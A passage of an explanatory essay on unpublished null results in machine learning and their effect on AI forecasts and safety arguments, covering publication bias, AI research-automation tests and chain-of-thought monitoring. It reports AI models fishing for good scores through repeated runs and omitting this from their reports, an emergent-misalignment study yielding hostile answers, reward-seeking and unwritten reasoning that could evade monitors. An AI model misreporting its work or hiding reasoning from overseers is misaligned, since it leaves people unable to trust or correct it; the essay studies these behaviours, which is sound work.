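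### Bugs, tuning and the price of a thorough search

Some of the resistance to publishing null results is reasonable, because a bug or a bad learning rate could explain why pretraining didn't help. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same weakness, since a small gain may depend on one lucky setting or a convenient choice of dataset. Rothermel and colleagues' learning-rate re-test supports them, as it showed that an untuned setting had produced a false success.

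A researcher can show that a method can work with one good setting and a fair baseline, but showing that it doesn't work requires trying enough settings to make it unlikely that a good one remains untried. If 5% of settings work, 59 random tries give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% work, it takes 299. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss for their smallest models, so a 95% chance of finding one would take 37 tries. Each try is a complete training run, and the search covers only the range of settings the researcher chose.

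A team can stop experimenting once it finds one setting that works, but to report a failure it has to run more experiments for each doubt a reviewer raises. Reviewers' habit of demanding extra experiments is therefore likely to hinder null results more than positive ones, though LazyReview doesn't test this.

In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) suggest reporting results for every reasonable setting instead of only the best one. Readers could then see whether a method failed in all of those settings or only some. This makes a null result more convincing, but it doesn't reduce the effort needed to produce one.

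Mistaken claims of success also go uncorrected in the published literature. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) give an example in a position paper on refutations. The developers of a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, claimed that it beat a widely used one, but another researcher found that they had tuned the older optimiser badly. He posted the correction on Twitter and never wrote a paper about it, because he thought the research community wouldn't value one.

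### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

Companies run the largest training experiments, and they have commercial reasons to keep results private. Google DeepMind is the best-documented case. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had tightened its rules on publication. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the story to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

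An embargo of this kind delays successes as well as failures. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind today releasing the papers on the transformer, the highly successful design behind modern language models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the claim most relevant to null results. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. They said it had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as protecting Google's image.

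All of this comes from unnamed staff, as reported by one newspaper. According to a blog post by Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that the rules tell researchers early on what they will be able to publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The reports establish that the company limits publication, but not how many null results it has withheld or whether other laboratories do the same.

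A company may also publish a failure only after a later success. Physical Intelligence, for example, published its null results with human video as the low end of a rising curve. Without the later gains, the company would have had much less reason to write a paper, and few outsiders could have run the experiment.

### Workshops for negative results

Researchers have set up small venues for results that the main conferences tend to turn away. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2025), which covers natural language processing, accepted 16 of its 25 submissions, or 64%. The organisers ask for work such as ablations that contradict earlier claims, simple baselines that work suspiciously well, and techniques that succeed in only one language family.

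One of the 16 papers describes a typical failure of transfer. Ostheimer, Kloft and Fellenz trained language models to recognise small changes of style, such as a switch to the future tense, hoping this would help the models recognise broader styles, such as Shakespeare's English or the wording of different Bible translations. With ordinary classification training, BERT improved on two of five datasets and got worse on three, while the related model RoBERTa improved on four. A second method, which they had expected to work, pushes different styles apart in the model's representations. It usually lowered accuracy. They suggest that it may push the styles too far apart, and that some small changes, such as tense, have little to do with the broader styles.

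Another paper in the volume reports that neurons specific to one language do not help transfer between languages. These results are useful to anyone about to try the same thing, but neither is likely to make the news.

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP has stayed small. Its ACL Anthology page lists 15 to 26 items a year from 2020 to 2025, or roughly 110 papers in total after allowing for front matter. By comparison, Lee reports nearly 20,000 submissions to a single large conference, ICLR, in 2026. The workshop's acceptance rate is 64%, so it stays small because too few people submit. Either they never write up their failures, or a workshop paper does little for their careers.

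A similar series, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, has run since 2020. Its 2025 proceedings contain 14 papers, including one on how pretrained forecasting models perform on cloud computing data. The programme for the 2026 workshop at ICLR, on where language models need to improve, lists more than 30 groups of authors. They include the teams behind the audit of mathematics models and the VERA test of voice assistants, so the workshop does attract some of the better-known work on failed transfer.

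The workshop is not guaranteed a place, because its organisers have to apply for each edition. ICLR (2026) received 135 valid workshop proposals and accepted 40, as many as it had rooms for.

Karl and colleagues want the practice to spread. They propose tracks for negative results in individual subfields, money for replication, and a section in competition winners' papers on their failed attempts. Winners lose nothing by admitting failures, because their publication is already guaranteed. A 2022 competition on identifying animals in camera-trap photographs encouraged entrants to report what hadn't worked.

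### Review before the results exist

For a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods, reviewers suggest changes, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the experiment finds. In the psychology comparison that Lee cites, 96% of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, against 44% of 71 registered reports.

Lee calls this a controlled test, but authors choose the format themselves and may choose it for claims they already doubt, which could explain some of the 52-point difference. Still, the format clearly gets null results into print, and no one has shown that appealing to reviewers' good judgement does.

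Gencoglu and colleagues proposed the same procedure for deep learning in 2019, and McGreivy and Hakim recommend it too. For a fast-moving field, Karl and colleagues suggest a looser version in which reviewers first judge the paper without its results and then check the complete version. This offers less protection, because reviewers can still reject the paper once they have seen the results.

Karl and colleagues report that preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before the experiment, has not caught on in machine learning despite a workshop devoted to it. Preregistration is difficult partly because researchers often can't say in advance which settings they will need. Bell and Kampman suggest registering the procedure for finding settings instead of the settings themselves, and keeping exploratory runs separate from the final test.

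Transfer experiments seem better suited to this than most machine learning research. Before training anything, a team can specify the source data, target test, baseline, tuning budget and smallest gain that would matter. Hong and colleagues specified much of this in advance for their laboratory trial and published its null result.

### A conference track for refutations

A journal can attach a correction to an article or retract it, but Schaeffer and colleagues say the largest machine learning conferences generally have no such procedure. They propose that these conferences add a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge each submission on its rigour, whether it addresses a central claim, and how influential the criticised work is. The criticised authors could take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

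Readers can easily miss a correction that isn't linked to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues mention Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents that other papers have cited nearly 14,000 times. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to gather this from comments on different websites. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite a critique in the online journal Distill that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

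Critics of a special track for refutations point out that important ones already get into the main tracks, and that a separate track could encourage hostility. Refutations can also be wrong. One team that challenged a method for making image classifiers harder to fool later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues accept these risks and propose strict review and a right of reply to address them. They also acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal.

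The track could have published Tan and colleagues' finding that forecasting systems did as well without their language models, because the finding contradicted published claims. But it would not help a team that tries a new kind of transfer, finds no gain and has no published claim to refute.

### Striking failures and dull ones

Some failures do reach many readers. In 2026 people were still applying the 2024 results of GSM-Symbolic, the test with altered school maths problems, to much newer models. Karl and colleagues observe that journals and conferences publish failures of established methods more readily than failures of new ones, and some of the former are classics. In 1994 researchers showed why early networks for sequences had trouble learning long-range connections, which led to a better design. The discovery that tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier started a field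 of research. The organisers of the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP keep a list of influential papers of this sort.

Even venues created for null results favour surprising ones. The call for papers I Can't Believe It's Not Better's *[CFP] ICLR 2026 Workshop* offers an award for the "most surprising negative results". Karl and colleagues think there is usually little sense in publishing a predictable failure. The refutation track would favour critiques of influential work. Each preference makes sense when space is limited, but together they favour failures that are unexpected or involve something famous.

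So striking failures may be over-reported while dull ones go unreported. This argument is based on examples, with no count comparable to that of the 232 abstracts, and some of the examples contradict it. Doc2Vec, for instance, was famous, yet its problems remained obscure. Perhaps a failure becomes news when it involves a widely used product, while a flaw in a research method interests only the specialists who rely on it.

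Suppose 100 teams each test whether some source training helps, using 200 questions per model, and the true effect is zero. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 4.85 points, as in the earlier example. About 95 teams will find no significant difference. Two or three will find a gain of roughly ten points or more, and two or three will find a loss of that size. If conferences publish the gains, and the losses attract attention as surprising failures, readers will see two large, conflicting effects when there is no effect at all. Averaging all 100 results would usually give an estimate within a point of zero.

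## What missing null results do to forecasts and safety arguments

A forecaster estimating how often transfer works can count only published experiments, and that count can be misleading. Suppose researchers run 100 transfer experiments and 30 succeed. They publish 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Readers then see 24 successes and 7 failures, a success rate of 77% instead of 30%.

The size of the error depends only on the ratio between the two publication rates:

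published odds of success = true odds × (share of successes published ÷ share of failures published)

The true odds of success are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by the ratio of 8 gives published odds of 3.43, which is the 77% success rate. With a ratio of 2, readers would see a success rate of 46%, and with a ratio of 20 they would see 90%. Anyone who knew the ratio could divide the published odds by it to recover the true rate of 30%, but nobody has measured the ratio for transfer experiments. The survey of abstracts on fluid equations doesn't provide it either, because the survey doesn't count work that researchers never wrote up.

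Now suppose 10 of the 70 failures are striking, and researchers publish 9 of those and 10% of the other 60. Readers see 24 successes and 15 failures. The published success rate, 62%, is closer to the truth, but readers get a less accurate picture of what failures look like, because 9 of the 15 published failures are striking, compared with 10 of the 70 that occurred. If 40 of the 70 were striking and the publication rates stayed the same, the published success rate would be 38%. That is close to the true rate, but only because the bias toward publishing striking failures offsets the bias toward publishing successes.

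The error grows when a prediction needs several transfers to work in a row. With three independent steps, a success rate of 77% per step gives a 46% chance that all three succeed, while 30% gives less than 3%. Real steps probably succeed or fail together to some extent, which would narrow the gap.

### Forecasts that go from code to research

Some of the best-known AI forecasts predict that AI will learn to write code, that coding skill will speed up AI research, and that faster research will produce systems that can do most other work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that forecasts of explosive progress depend on automating AI research, but most tests of that ability use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

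Researchers themselves make one such assumption. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen interviewed people who work on AI, and most predicted that a system able to solve the existing engineering tests would significantly accelerate their field. This is a modest claim about transfer, because faster coding can help a human researcher even if the AI has no good research ideas. They also thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they wanted harder, more open-ended tests.

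Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) makes a bolder case, based partly on the length of tasks AI can complete. By its figures, the best models in 2022 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds. That length rose to about 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in 2026. The article also argues that AI already automates a major part of AI research by writing and checking code.

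The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a similar chain from superhuman coding to superhuman research. Its supporting forecast adds time between AI mastering a benchmark of research engineering and reaching superhuman coding, to account for what the benchmark leaves out, such as very large codebases and work without quick feedback. The forecasters had to estimate much of that extra time by judgement. A record of failed attempts to get from benchmark tasks to these harder ones would have helped them.

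### Task lengths in different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives one way to check these forecasts by testing whether other fields show the same trend as METR's original software and research tasks. It compares models by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On the original tasks, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

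The trends were similar across domains, but the horizons themselves differed. Those for software, science questions and mathematics contests were fairly close together, while those for operating a computer through its screen were roughly a hundred times shorter. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people completed about 73% of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld test, in a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems of the time completed a little over 40%. Other systems could already find information in texts that would take a person days to read.

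A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months, or nearly four years at one every seven months. A forecaster who assumed that computer use was at the same level as software would be off by about that long, even with a perfect estimate of the trend.

The comparison can't show whether skill in one field caused progress in another, because it includes no models that skipped training in mathematics or code. Developers may have trained their models on each field separately, which would also produce parallel trends. A forecaster who takes these trends as evidence of transfer would expect progress in a field where nobody is training models, and might be wrong.

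Parts of the software trend itself rest on little data. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's tasks would take a person one to four hours, the range in which the best models were improving in 2025. If a model completes half of those 14 tasks, the margin of error is about 26 percentage points either way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a professional's day of work. The human completion times behind that figure are closer to those of a new hire or outside contractor than to those of someone who knows the project well.

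Large gaps can close quickly, though. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart described in *The Epoch Brief* a test of models playing the strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. They also did fairly well at a sequel released in 2026, so they weren't relying only on what they had read about the older game. At the hardest setting of the original, the best model won 20% of its games, while top human players win about 85%. A forecast that still relied on 2025 figures for computer use would be badly out of date.

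METR is running into a different problem with its own measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Inventing a training method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested the link from coding to research more directly. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining, giving each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

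On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and at equal running time the part that counted achieved only 15%, which seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

Both models wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol's report omitted its own. This is the publication filter within a single project, and it could become a larger problem as AI agents run more of the experiments that forecasts depend on.

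Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still didn't match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. The experiment used one target method and a handful of models, which makes it a poor basis for estimating a general success rate. But a second experiment had a similar outcome. AI as Normal Technology describes agents that had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

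However, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol needed only a brief prompt to choose the settings and hardware for training another model and then run the job. Together, these results support the view of the people Owen interviewed in 2024 that AI can take over much of the engineering before it can take over the research.

### Office work and open mathematical problems

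In October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 of its own ordinary tasks, including designing graphics, writing short reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt and about as much background as a new employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

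One of the failures was a false null result. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

The test also has a selection effect. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That is sensible for a test meant to track what AI still can't do, but the remaining tasks understate how much of the work AI can already do.

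Hong (2026) tested newer models for the November round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

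A similar mismatch appears between mathematics and software. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 on its index for software, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Both comparisons show that a forecaster can't infer one kind of ability from another, even among the best models of the same month, but neither measures transfer, since the models differ in all their training.

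The same year brought AI's greatest successes in mathematics, as models solved some of the field's best-known open problems. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* mentions GPT-5.4 Pro's solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, after it had helped solve long-open problems.

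These results can't be memorised answers, because nobody had an answer to memorise. They still don't prove that AI can now do any work that requires intelligence. A model can check a proof step by step and a computer can confirm it, but nobody can check in the same way whether an experiment was worth running or a chart is too cluttered. The audit of models trained on mathematics found real but uneven gains elsewhere, and these results from 2026 look much the same at a far higher level of ability. Forecasts can reasonably assume some transfer from mathematics and code, but the Epoch results are, for now, evidence against full and immediate transfer.

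### Failed tests as grounds for a release

In AI safety, a null result can be good news. Under the inability argument, a developer tries to get a dangerous ability out of a model, fails, and concludes that the model is safe to release because it couldn't do serious harm even if someone wanted it to. Google DeepMind reasons this way about whether its models can automate AI research. According to the forecaster FutureSearch, the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's danger thresholds for this ability as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that the company will report crossing one by late 2027.

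The argument is hardest to make for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. Ordinary tests show what such a model can do now, but not what it could do after someone fine-tunes it for harm. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to produce the worst case themselves (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They used RL to make the larger model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous abilities.

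The fine-tuned model scored lower than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly better than other open models at biology. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release gpt-oss.

Testing a model after researchers have tried to produce the ability gives better evidence than testing the unmodified model, but test scores still don't directly measure harm. o3 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial with beginners, and that trial's uncertainty interval included the possibility that the models more than doubled the small share who finished, so the comparison with o3 can't be more reassuring than the evidence about o3 itself.

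A few failed attempts can also be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, testers who try 20 times have a 36% chance of seeing no successes. Someone who can make 100 attempts and recognise a success has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The publication filter works differently for safety arguments, because a developer has good reason to publish a failed attempt to bring out a dangerous ability if the failure supports a release. But readers seldom learn how many training methods the developer tried or how well it tuned them. An outside team that repeated the attempt and also failed would strengthen the case, though it would have less reason to publish a result that confirms what everyone already believes. As a positive control, testers could show that the same fine-tuning brings out a harmless ability of similar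 difficulty.

### When the reassurance runs out

A failed attempt to produce a dangerous ability is evidence about one model, trained with the methods and tools available at the time. After an open release, the model's weights stay the same, but fine-tuning methods improve, computing gets cheaper and people build better software around the model. The developer can't recall the weights when the null result no longer holds. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can at least test again and tighten its safeguards.

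OpenAI's finding also contains an absolute claim, that gpt-oss falls short of a dangerous level, and a relative one, that it adds little to what other open models offer. The absolute claim gets weaker as fine-tuning improves, while the relative claim gets stronger as better open models come out. A reader who hears only that "the tests found no serious risk" can't tell which claim that conclusion rests on.

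Claims about open models as a group go out of date sooner. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a dangerous cyber ability that first appears in a closed model would reach open ones about half a year later. The estimate is rough, since some of the scores come from only a few tests. Still, once the best closed model passes a test, developers should not rely for long on an old finding that open models fail it. A change in fine-tuning methods or a large jump in a related ability would also be a reason to repeat the test early.

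### Does hard reasoning have to be written down?

Another safety argument rests on a supposed limit of the models' design. A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next piece. For a longer chain of reasoning, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gives people a chance to oversee AI, because a model working on a hard enough task would have to reveal some of its plan in writing.

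The early null results on latent reasoning were weak evidence that a model can't plan sabotage without writing out its reasoning. The models tested couldn't combine even two facts without writing out the steps, but those facts were invented and had been learned in fine-tuning. Newer models have since linked two real facts, and sometimes three, without doing so.

Some of the results are a problem for anyone who hopes to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, because text that reveals nothing about that reasoning can still improve the model's answers. In one test, Gemini 3 Pro had to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. It was right 20% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 80% of the time when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question.

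Every model was still at or near chance on chains of four remembered facts, but recall may be the problem. When the prompt contained tables of the necessary facts and several copies of the question, Claude Opus 4.5 got chains of four right more than 75% of the time without writing any steps. The null result on remembered facts therefore doesn't set a limit on the number of steps. However, looking things up in a table is easier than most reasoning, so this doesn't show that the model can do four difficult steps.

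The argument from written reasoning still holds in a weaker form. A model planning a week-long attack on a computer network would almost certainly have to write much of the plan down, but deciding to leave a flaw in a piece of code might take only two or three steps. People who rely on the argument should therefore state how many steps of unwritten reasoning they assume a model can't do, and test each new model at that number.

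### Transfer that nobody expected

People can expect transfer that doesn't happen, or trust a failure that later reverses. They can also wrongly assume that training on a narrow task won't change a model's behavior elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. But about 20% of the model's answers to a set of open questions unrelated to code were harmful or hostile, including some that argued AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to those questions.

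In a control, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to teach a security class. The assistant wrote the same code, but the model did not become hostile, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause hostility. The model trained without that explanation had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user, and applied it beyond coding. As in transfer, training on one task changed behavior on others, though the change was not a gain on a target task.

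Researchers were studying something else when they found that training a model on insecure code can make it hostile. Nobody had published a null result on this question because nobody had thought to test it. Someone writing a safety argument can easily assume that a kind of training data is harmless when its effect on the model's behavior hasn't been tested.

One remedy is to test every combination and publish the whole grid. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes one such experiment. A research group fine-tuned a model to have more or less of each of 24 traits, and measured how each round of training changed all 24. Before releasing the results, the group invited outsiders to predict part of the grid. Scores measured how well the predicted ranking of effects matched the real one, and the highest possible score was 0.85. The best outside entry, called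 Quine, scored 0.36 ignoring the cells it left blank, and 0.28 counting them as predictions of no effect. Under the second rule, the best entry overall was a theory based on human psychology, which scored 0.30. People can therefore predict side effects of training better than chance, but not well enough to replace testing.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues make a more formal attempt at prediction. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during RL. They want to measure the pressures that training puts on a trait, so that developers can find and remove pressures that favour misaligned behaviour.

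This simplified example shows how such a pressure works, though it doesn't use the paper's own formula. Suppose a model shows some habit in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.5. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the habit rises to 23% of attempts after one round and 61% after ten. The habit spreads because it is correlated with higher reward, even though nobody rewarded it on purpose.

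If each of the ten rounds uses a different kind of task, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced once and stops at 23%. A habit that works in all ten, such as figuring out what the grader wants to see, still reaches 61%. The framework similarly predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many settings, such as seeking reward.

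Varied training let Physical Intelligence's robots learn from human video, and developers would like it to carry skill in mathematics over to other work. But it may also spread habits they don't want.

Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed so far. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of an RL run and taught them that the grader favored different behavior from what users wanted. Later versions acted more in line with what the grader favored. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, but did not find the effect. Olmo's RL may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may be specific to o3's training. vigji did the work during a training course and posted the null result, with the code and every output, on the forum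 LessWrong on 4 December 2026.
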